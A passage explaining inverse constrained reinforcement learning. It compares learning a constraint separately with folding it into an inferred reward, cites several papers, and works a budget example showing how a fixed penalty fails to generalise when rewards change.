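Inferring a constraint separately from the reward is computationally harder than ordinary IRL. A typical method adjusts the constraint in an outer loop and, inside it, searches for both a policy and the right penalty for violating the constraint. Ordinary IRL doesn't need to search for a penalty. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that for a broad class of constraints, the problem reduces to ordinary IRL. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post on the same work, reports that on simulated robots, the simpler method did as well as or better than methods with the extra search.

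That is good evidence for plain reward inference when the new agent will do the expert's own task, and it agrees with the early success of the GAIL-style penalty in Anwar and colleagues' tests. The case is weaker when the task or the environment changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that including the constraint in a reward makes learning more stable but makes the constraint harder to generalise. An engineer could infer a reward and then convert it into a constraint, but according to the survey this would probably be no simpler than learning the constraint directly. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and describes a similar trade-off between reducing complexity and generalising.

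One problem is that the right penalty depends on how much reward the agent can gain. In the budget example, a penalty of 1 for A makes the two actions tie. If the reward for A later rises to 2 and the limit is still 0.3, the expert still takes A 30% of the time. An agent with the old penalty gains 1 from every A, so it takes A at every step, which is more than three times the limit. Kim, Swamy and colleagues avoid this by sharing the constraint between tasks but setting the penalty separately for each one, which a single reward inferred from all the tasks together can't do.
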